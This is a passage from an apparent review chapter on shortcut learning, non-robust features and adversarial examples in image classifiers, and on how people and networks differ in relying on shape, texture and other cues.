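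Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added artificial shortcuts to large sets of medical images, including chest X-rays and brain scans. They trained a "teacher" network on a small subset chosen to be free of the shortcut, then trained a "student" on the large corrupted set while also training it to match the teacher's class probabilities at both the output and intermediate layers. In many cases the student did about as well as a network trained on clean data, even on images from other sources.

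Matching the intermediate layers worked better than matching only the last one, possibly because shortcuts spread over the whole image and shortcuts confined to one spot showed up differently across the layers. The student never saw clean data directly, but the teacher did, so Boland and colleagues relied on more than the narrow data to get the correct feature. They showed that a small amount of better data can help a lot if someone knows how to choose it.

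### Faint patterns that predict the label

Nobody plants cues in most collections, so the experiments above leave open whether ordinary pictures contain anything comparable. Ilyas and colleagues set out to show that they do. Their definition of a useful feature, given earlier, requires that $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$ be at least some positive $\rho$. A useful feature is also robustly useful if, for some positive $\gamma$,

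$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to the picture $x$, for example all changes below a certain size, and the infimum corresponds to the change that harms the feature most. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered pictures but fails this test for every $\gamma\geq 0$.

A simple case shows which features fail. Let $f$ measure how far a picture lies along one direction in the space of all possible pictures, for instance the direction from less green to more green. Suppose the pictures in the collection have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ along that direction. Since features are scaled to a variance of one, moving a picture by one unit changes $f$ by $1/\sigma$. A change of length $\varepsilon$ can then lower $y\cdot f(x)$ by up to $\varepsilon/\sigma$, so what remains of the feature's usefulness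 is

$$\rho-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

With $\rho=0.6$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the usefulness of greenness falls only to 0.55 if greenness varies widely ($\sigma=10$). If a faint texture predicts the class equally well but varies little ($\sigma=0.1$), its usefulness falls to $-4.4$, so a change too small to notice makes the texture strongly predict the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because the loss depends on $\rho$ and not on $\sigma$.

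Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general version for two classes with bell-curve distributions. For a given total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in all directions. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the most harmful permitted version of each picture, makes the classifier less sensitive along directions in which the data vary little, even when those directions help it classify unaltered pictures.

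### Two ways to rebuild a training set

To test the idea on real pictures, the researchers first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they recorded the activity in the last layer before the output of an adversarially trained network. Then they took another picture at random and gradually changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity. They gave the resulting picture the first picture's label. It should contain the features the robust network used, while any others come from the random starting picture and have no link with the label.

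A new network trained in the ordinary way on this "robust" dataset was fairly accurate on both normal and attacked test pictures. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The resulting pictures looked more like their random starting points than like the pictures whose labels they carried. A network trained on them still had good accuracy on normal pictures but almost no resistance to attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, list accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures as 0.854 for the robust set and 0.823 for the control. The same held for new networks whose architecture differed from that of the network used to build the data.

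The other construction goes further by keeping a picture's visible content but making it useless or misleading for predicting the label. The researchers took a picture of, say, a dog, chose a target class such as cat, and altered the picture imperceptibly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". After doing this for the whole collection, they trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

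One version of the experiment gave each picture a random target, so what people can see in it had almost no relation to its label. The other gave all pictures of a class the same target, so every picture labelled "cat" might show a dog. The table gives accuracy on normal test pictures for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
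|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, one target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% and about 11% of the time. The altered training sets look mislabelled to a person, yet networks trained on them recognise normal cats as cats. If the network in the last row had learned from its training pictures that things that look like dogs are called "cat", it would have got normal test pictures systematically wrong. It was right often enough that it must have learned from the alterations.

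The result was surprising because many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as a flaw of individual models. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) describe this as the view that classifiers are oversensitive to directions that mean nothing in real pictures. If the alterations followed only such directions, they would have taught a new network nothing about unaltered pictures, and its accuracy should have been near chance. The experiment therefore shows that at least some of the alterations contain patterns that also predict the class of unaltered pictures.

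An alteration designed to fool one network often fools others. The same idea explains this if networks trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the version of the dataset with one target per class. The better an architecture did on normal pictures after this training, the more often the original network's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture.

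### The 2019 discussion

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations might also contain traces of visible features. Suppose a robust feature has the value $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an alteration can move it by 0.1. With random targets, half of the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages zero before the alteration. Every alteration moves it 0.1 towards the target, which creates a weak but consistent link between the visible feature and the right label. A network could learn to distinguish cats from dogs using only that link.

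Engstrom and colleagues accepted the leakage objection for random targets but pointed to the version with one target per class. If every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, the visible feature starts at $-1$ and the alteration moves it only to $-0.9$. It still points away from "cat", so leakage cannot explain accuracy above guessing. They add that networks trained on this version relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones when tested on normal pictures. This reply seems sufficient, though it means the 43.7% is stronger evidence than the 63.3%.

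*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised another objection, that the experiment leaves out some kinds of adversarial examples. Nakkiran constructed examples that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network cannot learn to classify normal pictures from them. He also built a dataset on which ordinary networks became vulnerable only if there was label noise or overfitting. So some adversarial examples are flaws of a particular model. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, only that repairing such flaws would not end the problem, since some alterations exploit features that predict the class. They also thought that Nakkiran's construction strengthened their account of transfer, because the examples that did not transfer were also the ones a new network could not learn from.

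Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the result was a special case of learning from a model's errors. He trained a network on unaltered images that another model had labeled, all of them incorrectly, and the network still did well on a normal test set. He explained that a moderately good model may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a meadow as a frog. A new network trained on this mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which is often right.

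Engstrom and colleagues agreed with the mechanism and saw it as support for their view, because the new network can do well only if the features behind the errors are good predictors. But Wallace's comment shows that learning from labels that look absurd to people is not by itself a sign of invisible features, since people can plainly see the green meadow. The evidence for faint patterns in the original experiment is the small size of the alterations.

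Another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), identified a gap in the definition of useful non-robust features. The sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one may meet the definition, even though the fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition permits this but answered that their experiment rules it out. With such a feature, the alterations to the images would have flipped only the useless part, and a network trained on the altered images would have associated the useful part with the wrong class.

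Nobody in the discussion refuted the central experiment. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical treatment of the dispute, notes that even initially sceptical commentators replicated and extended the results. It also raises the question of whether the features are real aspects of the world, which is separate from whether they predict labels in CIFAR-10.

### Parts of objects or separate traces

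A faint pattern could be unrelated to the object, such as a trace of the camera, or a small part of something people recognise, such as the fine texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tried to find out which kind networks use. They trained networks on altered and relabelled pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that only non-robust features helped. They then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt from a robust network's activity, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the faint patterns had nothing to do with the visible ones, the networks should do no better than guessing.

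With random targets, the networks scored between 21% and 24% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing gives 10%. With one target per class, they scored between 11% and 15%. These networks had learned from pictures whose visible features pointed to the wrong class, so they should have scored below 10% if faint and visible patterns were unconnected. On a nine-class set of ImageNet pictures, they scored between 21% and 25%. Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features respond to small components of patterns that people recognise.

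The effect is modest and doesn't rule out other kinds of traces. Springer and colleagues' results also suggest that the size of the original effect depends on how the networks are trained. On normal CIFAR-10 pictures, their networks scored 46.8% with random targets and 21.9% with one target per class. Both scores are above guessing but well below the 63.3% and 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported.

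### Whether the features help other kinds of learning

Li and colleagues challenged the word "useful". A person who plants a meaningless mark in the pictures of one class also creates a feature that predicts the label, and they argued that a truly useful feature should help a network learn in other ways too. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet by the method of matching activity, using networks trained on labels. Then they trained networks on each version with four kinds of learning:

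- supervised learning, which uses the labels;
- contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture;
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches;
- diffusion, in which it removes added noise.

The last three kinds of learning do not use labels, so Li and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's representation. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same kind of learning on normal pictures, so a score of 1 means that no accuracy was lost.

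On Tiny-ImageNet, the score for supervised learning was 0.88 with robust features and 0.65 with non-robust ones, and the score for diffusion was 0.86 with robust features and 0.14 with non-robust ones. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.79 with robust features and 0.43 with non-robust ones. The lowest CIFAR-10 scores across all four kinds of learning were 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples made for one kind of learning rarely fooled networks trained with another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

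Networks trained on the robust dataset with methods other than supervised learning had hardly any resistance to attacks. Even the supervised network had only limited resistance to AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than Ilyas and colleagues used in their original tests. This weakens the claim that filtering the training data is enough to produce a robust classifier.

Li and colleagues' result is consistent with the relabelling experiment. The original definition requires only a correlation with the label, which non-robust features still have, given the score of 0.65. The low scores may be due to the training task. A faint pattern that separates cats from dogs matters a great deal when the loss depends on the label, but very little when the task is to restore a picture's pixels, because it accounts for little of their variation. In addition, the non-robust dataset contained only patterns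 that a supervised network had used. A diffusion model might use other faint patterns, which would fit the poor transfer of adversarial examples between kinds of learning.

The result suggests that how useful a feature is depends on the range of training tasks as well as the range of images. A network trained both to name objects and to fill in missing parts of them may gain less from a pattern that helps with only one of these tasks. Li and colleagues propose combining adversarial training across several kinds of learning, but in their experiments they trained each network with one kind at a time.

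### Many features in few units

The accounts so far look for the weakness in the data. Superposition offers a cause inside the network. A layer with $d$ units can represent $d$ features without any overlap, by giving each its own perpendicular direction. Networks seem to represent many more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, of length one, then reading off feature $j$ gives

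$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small, because only a few features are present in any one picture.

An attacker can use the overlap between features to cause a large change in a model's reading of one of them. Suppose a feature for "cat" overlaps with a hundred others by 0.1 each, and the attacker can change any feature's strength by at most 0.1. Changing only the cat feature raises its reading by 0.1. Also changing all the others in the right direction adds $100\times 0.1\times 0.1=1$, so the reading rises by 1.1, eleven times as much. The change looks like noise to a person, since the hundred features may have nothing to do with cats.

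In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, from every input down to one input in ten. Rare features seldom occur together, so representing them in overlapping directions, known as superposition, causes little error on average, and the networks do it more. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to small alterations of their inputs, though vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

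The relation also held in reverse. After adversarial training, the small networks had less superposition, and in the example Gorton and Lewis examined, the average interference was about half as large. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet-18, a real image classifier, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the classifier's internal activity from a few features at a time. Its reconstruction errors were smaller for more robust classifiers, as expected if these had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for this, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet change superposition in a real model and observe the effect on its robustness.

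Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task in which every input number is genuine evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so there are no faint misleading patterns to learn. The network had to pass the evidence through fewer units than there were classes, which made the classes' representations overlap, and it was still vulnerable to small changes that left the right answer the same. The researchers derived which change would do the most damage given these overlaps. The attacks they found by following the network's gradients matched it closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random changes scored 0).

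That match is fairly weak evidence, because the network is linear and its gradients depend on the same overlaps as the prediction. The transfer result is more informative. As the arrangement of features in separately trained networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. The pattern of correlations in the training inputs made the arrangements alike. Stevinson and colleagues also found attacks with the predicted structure in image classifiers, mostly ones to which they had added a narrow layer. They consider superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and think it complements explanations based on the data.

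Gorton and Lewis also suggest that, in the relabelled pictures, an alteration that makes a network label a dog as a cat contains small amounts of many features that interfere with the cat feature. These features are useful in their own right, so a new network that learns from such alterations picks up something true about normal pictures. On this reading, the alterations need not contain one invisible sign of a cat. There isn't yet enough evidence to choose between the two readings, and both may be right for different alterations.

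### What broader pictures might change

The planted cues and rebuilt datasets show that image networks can use almost any pattern that predicts the label, including a single pixel or a texture people cannot see. They may do so even when the same picture contains a visible feature they could use instead. But nearly all of these experiments kept the underlying image collection fixed. Malhotra and colleagues came closest to varying its breadth when they left the pixel out of some pictures, but the pixel never pointed to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on new pictures from the same collections they had altered.

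The effect of a broader collection would depend on where the faint patterns come from. If they come from how one group of pictures was taken or processed, adding pictures from other sources should weaken their link with the label, as random backgrounds weaken the link between grass and cows. If they are small parts of the objects themselves, as Springer and colleagues' results suggest for some of them, they will also predict the label in the new pictures, and training will still reinforce the model's use of them.

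Superposition could even have the opposite effect. A broader collection probably contains more features, each present in a smaller share of the pictures. In Gorton and Lewis's small networks, rarer features led to more overlap and more vulnerability. A network of fixed size trained on the broader collection might then stop relying on backgrounds but become easier to fool with tiny alterations. Testing this would require training the same network on a narrower and a broader collection and measuring both kinds of failure.

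## People and networks given the same classification task

Many of the cues in the previous section were too faint for people to notice, so we wouldn't expect people to use them. It is fairer to compare people and networks on the same new task, with cues that both can see. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) built such a task in *Feature blindness*.

### Five categories of invented objects

Each picture shows an artificial object made of 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background. The patches form one long and four short straight segments, each horizontal or vertical. Each of the five categories has its own arrangement of segments, which the researchers call its "shape". The object's position and the number, size and colours of its patches vary between pictures, so memorising individual pictures does not help.

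Each category also had a second cue, which differed between experiments:

- patch location: a patch of a particular colour always appeared at the same place in the picture;
- segment colour: one of the five segments always had a particular colour;
- patch size: the patches had a particular average size;
- overall colour: all the patches had the same colour.

People could see even the smallest of these cues. In a pilot study, they looked at a marked patch and then, after a blank screen, clicked on the patch at the same position in a second picture. The median click landed only a quarter of a patch's width from the centre.

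In the main experiments, groups of 25 people learned the categories online. They saw each training picture for one second, chose a category and found out whether they were right. They saw 300 training pictures in all, and after every 60 they took a test of 40 new pictures without feedback. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

The researchers compared people with two other learners. One was ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, which then trained on 2,000 of the new pictures until its loss stopped falling. The other was an ideal statistical learner that starts with no preference among features and counts how often each one goes with each category. For a picture with features $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ it computes

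$$P(c\mid x)\;\propto\;P(c)\prod_f \frac{N_{f,c}(x_f)+1}{\sum_v \big(N_{f,c}(v)+1\big)},$$

where $N_{f,c}(v)$ is the number of training pictures of category $c$ in which feature $f$ had the value $v$. Its score indicates how much the training pictures reveal to someone with a perfect memory and no habits.

The test pictures were of four kinds. In Both pictures, the shape and the second cue indicated the same category, as in training. Conflict pictures combined the shape of one category with the second cue of another. Shape pictures had a familiar shape but no informative second cue, and Non-shape pictures had the second cue but scattered segments. The researchers scored Non-shape pictures by the category of the second cue and the other three kinds by the category of the shape, so the pattern of scores shows which cues a learner uses.

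| Learner uses | Both | Conflict | Shape | Non-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | high | high | high | low |
| Second cue only | high | low | low | high |
| Both | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

### When both cues predict the category

In the first version of each experiment, shape and the second cue both predicted the category perfectly. The ideal learner used both. It did well on Shape and Non-shape pictures, and on Conflict pictures it gave the shape's category a probability of about a half. (With patch location the second cue won, because white space where the other categories have their patches is also evidence.)

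ResNet-50 learned something about shape in three of the four experiments but relied more on the second cue in all four. On Conflict pictures, it chose the shape's category no more often than it would have by guessing.

People classified 70% to 89% of the Both pictures correctly, depending on the experiment. When the second cue was patch location, segment colour or patch size, they did about as well on Conflict and Shape pictures but scored only 20% to 24% on Non-shape pictures, which is no better than guessing. They had learned the shapes but apparently nothing about the second cue, even though it was always right.

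The results for overall colour were different. Of the 25 people, 12 relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. This split was visible only in the individual scores, because the average scores suggested that people used both cues, as the ideal learner did.

### When the second cue predicts better

In the second version, only 80% of the training pictures had a familiar shape. The other 20% had scattered segments, while the second cue still matched the correct class in every picture. ResNet-50 now relied almost entirely on the second cue, and in most of the experiments its accuracy on Shape pictures fell close to chance.

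People kept using shape. Their accuracy on Non-shape pictures was still between 18% and 24% for patch location, segment colour and patch size. With overall colour, 7 of 25 people relied on shape, compared with 12 in the first version. This may mean that people do respond to how predictive a cue is if they can learn it easily, but in groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

Switching features would have brought only a modest gain. Shape was sometimes absent but never indicated the wrong category, so a person who used shape and guessed on the scattered pictures would be right 84% of the time. Malhotra and colleagues found nobody who switched features during training, and suggest that people kept a feature as long as it brought enough reward. The experiment therefore does not show what people would do if shape began to indicate the wrong category.

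### When there is no shape to learn

The researchers also tested whether people would learn the second cue if shape was not available. They scattered the segments in every training picture, which left only the second cue. Ten people trained on each cue, with 500 pictures.

| Only cue available | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall colour | 98.7% |
| Patch size | 52.4% |
| Segment colour | 21.5% |
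| Patch location | 17.5% |

ResNet-50 learned all four cues well. People learned overall colour quickly and patch size partly, but they learned nothing about segment colour or patch location, even though no shape competed with these cues.

Participants might not have thought to look at one segment or one patch. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment in which they told people which kind of cue to look for and showed them two examples with the cue highlighted. They also displayed each picture for three seconds instead of one and paid a larger bonus. Accuracy was still at chance for segment colour and patch location. Each group again had only ten people, but everyone classified 75 test pictures, so any substantial learning would probably have shown up.

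People's results were also similar when the researchers showed the pictures for only a tenth of a second and made them small enough to take in at a glance. One remaining difference is the amount of training. The network went through 2,000 pictures repeatedly, whereas people saw a few hundred once each. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that with much more practice, some people might switch to a better cue such as patch size.

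### A network that had learned to use shape

People had spent their lives recognising objects by shape before they did the task, so the researchers also tried to make the network rely on shape. They used a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the surface style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture is of little use for recognising objects in these pictures, and networks trained on them rely more on shape.

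This network did use shape more in the new task. When both cues predicted equally well, it sometimes resembled the ideal learner. But when the second cue predicted better, it relied on that cue, as the ordinary network had. This happened even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last one.

The frozen network is harder to compare with the others because it learned the task less well. Its accuracy on the training pictures levelled off somewhere above 70%, while the other networks exceeded 99%. Freezing also preserved only the features the network computes. The new last layer determines how much each feature counts, and it learned this from the new pictures alone. The earlier training had given the network usable shape features but no lasting tendency to rely on them.

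### Texture and shape in photographs

Stylized-ImageNet comes from an earlier comparison that used photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They asked people and networks to assign each picture to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet, an older convolutional network. Many answers matched neither, because a good part of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

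Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks can classify ImageNet pictures without using shape. A network limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. The same kind of network reached only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the researchers had made texture vary independently of the object, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 relied much less on texture, and its answers matched shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

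For years this was the standard account of how people and networks differ. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in the pictures and the procedure:

1. The "textures" contain more than texture. They carry colour and pieces of contour as well, so a picture of a boat with the texture of chairs contains recognisable bits of chair.
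2. The texture covers the whole picture, including the background, whereas the shape cue is confined to the object. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from everywhere, so they receive more evidence for the texture's category.
3. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 kinds of object. This may have encouraged them to go by shape, especially when they were unsure.

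They also object that a forced choice between two cues shows which one determines the answer, which may not be the one that matters most in normal pictures. The three faults make the old percentages hard to interpret, but the human result was so one-sided that the icons are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a six-by-six grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people classified the pictures by clicking on written names, with an extra button for unclear pictures. The table gives accuracy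 on the altered pictures as a share of the same person's or model's accuracy on the unaltered ones. The figures for people are averages.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
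| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture but only 28% when shuffling disrupted local shape, the contours of an object's parts. Since shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept more of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape.

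By their own measurements, the filter left about half of the original texture in the pictures, so the 80% does not measure how the network would do with none. The shuffling test is also imperfect, because it creates artificial edges between the pieces and because modern training methods often cover or cut out parts of pictures, which may prepare a network for shuffled ones. People lost only 2% of their accuracy to the texture filter, while the standard ResNet50 lost about 20%, so the network still depended on fine surface detail more than people did.

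Burgert and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that a standard network relies on small-scale detail, and they differ mainly over whether to call it texture or local shape. A piece of the six-by-six grid is about 37 pixels wide, and at that size a row of bottle necks could count as either. The new results also qualify the view that people rely on overall shape. People kept 97% of their accuracy after the three-by-three shuffle, so they can manage well with an object's parts in ordinary photographs. In the five-way task the parts were uninformative, so the overall arrangement was the only shape information available.

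CLIP, which learns to match pictures with written descriptions, came closest to people overall. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from language encourages more human-like features. But CLIP's training pictures were also far more numerous and varied than ImageNet, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of the data. Neither seems necessary for a high score on local shape, since DeiT, a transformer designed for training on ImageNet alone, kept 73%, more than any of the convolutional networks. A newer design does not guarantee human-like results either, as EfficientNet did even worse than the standard ResNet50 on local shape.

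The training data also affect these profiles. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 from scratch on medical images, it depended more on colour than networks trained on everyday photographs did, except when the images were chest X-rays, which are grey. When they trained it on aerial and satellite images, it depended more on texture. This is probably appropriate, since fields and residential areas differ more in texture than in outline.

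### People's sensitivity to adversarial patterns

Networks also respond to patterns so faint that people seem not to perceive them, such as the non-robust features of the previous section. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people tried to guess the labels that networks had given to misleading pictures. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had classified as objects such as a pinwheel or a bagel. People chose between the network's label and the label of another picture. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 98% of them did better than chance.

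A person could pick the network's label over a random one by matching colours, since a round golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the network's second choice, for example "pretzel" instead of "bagel". People still tended to agree with the network on 71% of the pictures. When people could choose from all 48 labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance on 79% of the pictures.

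Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, challenge this interpretation. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely across participants and pictures, and they attribute the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of pictures, the labels offered and other details of the design, agreement fell to near chance. Most of the disputed patterns are also easy to see, even if they look meaningless at first. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could identify the target of an attack that changes every pixel by a tiny amount.

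Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested attacks of that kind in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. In the most informative version, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, but one copy was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The question was about cats in some blocks and trucks in others, so people could not answer both questions correctly just by picking the more distorted copy.

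In this version, people chose the copy that the attack predicted slightly more often than chance, by an average of 5 to 7 percentage points across all sizes of alteration (95% confidence interval). Even when no colour value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials. This effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but reliable with 389 participants. A network that had played no part in making the alterations chose the predicted copy on 85.3% of trials. People's excess of 2 percentage points over chance was about one eighteenth of the network's 35.3.

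When Veerabadran and colleagues compared image alterations made with a transformer and with a convolutional network, people judged the transformer's to be more like the target class about 61% of the time. The transformer's alterations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people were somewhat more likely to choose a picture whose alteration contained stronger edges. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that many non-robust features are small components of patterns people recognise.

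These results don't contradict the failures in the five-way task. When an image is altered towards "cat", people can draw on what they already know about cats. They have no such knowledge of a coloured patch in an invented object until they learn which category it goes with.

### How much the training data explain

One explanation for the differences is that people and networks receive different visual input. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) argue for this explanation in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained networks on pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, using either the shape or the texture as the right answer. The clearest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, in which both answers are equally recoverable. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as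 the small one, so nothing in their design prevents them from using shape.

The researchers then looked for causes in how networks train on ImageNet and found one in random cropping. This standard method shows the network a different part of each picture every time, sometimes as little as 8% of it. A small crop cuts off most of an object's outline but preserves its texture. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's share of shape choices from 19.5% to 28.4%.

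Photographs in standard collections also tend to be well lit, while people see objects in all kinds of light. Hermann and colleagues therefore altered some training pictures by distorting their colours, blurring them or adding noise. The table shows the results as they added these changes one after another. Every row includes random crops.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape choices | ImageNet accuracy |
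|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the network's architecture or training objective. The shape percentages come from the cue-conflict pictures that Burgert and colleagues criticise. However, accuracy on hand-drawn sketches, which have little texture, also rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, and this is independent evidence of a change. Even so, a shape percentage of 62.2% is far below the human figure, and the last gains in shape choices came with a drop in ordinary accuracy.

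Hermann and colleagues also found that networks contain more shape information than they use. A linear classifier reading the last convolutional layer of a standard AlexNet could identify the shape in 77.9% of conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%. Shape became harder to read out in the later layers, which produce the label. The last stage of training affected how much the answer depended on shape, as it did with the frozen network in the five-way task.

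Training data can thus explain much about which features a network relies on, but not why people keep using shape in a new setting where another cue works better and networks switch to it. Training data may also fail to teach networks to represent shape as people do. In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects* (Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues, 2023), people were especially sensitive to changes in the relations between an object's parts, while convolutional networks were equally sensitive to all the deformations tested. Training networks on data in which only such relations indicated the category did not make them more sensitive to relations in general. The researchers suggest that people treat an image as evidence about an object in the world, and so see a changed relation as a change in that object.

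### Limits of attention and memory

*Feature blindness* offers a different explanation, based on how much a person can keep in mind. To learn the segment-colour cue, for example, someone might have to remember the colours of all five segments, compare them with earlier pictures of the same category and rule out the colours that do not recur. This may exceed the capacity of visual memory. Networks have no comparable limit, and convolutional networks can even learn to sort pictures of random noise into a thousand arbitrary categories.

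The evidence for this account is indirect, because the researchers did not measure participants' memory or vary the load on it. The account does fit the experiment in which people knew what to look for and still failed. A preference for shape cannot explain that failure, because there was no shape they could have used instead.

Memory limits do not explain everything either. People could partly learn patch size when it was the only cue, but they ignored it when shape was also available. Overall colour was easy to learn, with people reaching 94.4% accuracy after 100 training pictures, yet about half the people who could use either colour or shape relied on shape. If people always took the easiest cue, nearly all would have used colour. Some prior preference for shape, or the habit of keeping the first rule that works, must also contribute. Both explanations are probably partly right. Experience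 makes people likely to try shape first, and limited attention and memory make the other cues hard to learn, so people have little reason to give up shape while it works.

### Training on the visual diet of a child

The two explanations partly overlap, because a person's limits also affect what that person experiences. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) reproduced this development when training image networks. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training pictures to match. In one version, each pass through the data stood for two months of life. The pictures started out blurred and nearly grey, and became sharper and more colourful during training.

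The treatment of contrast turned out to matter most. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different widths and strengths. At simulated age $t$, in months, the procedure deletes every pattern whose power is below

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)},$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly it falls. Near birth only the strong patterns remain, and these mostly carry an object's overall structure. Weak patterns, which carry much of the texture, return later.

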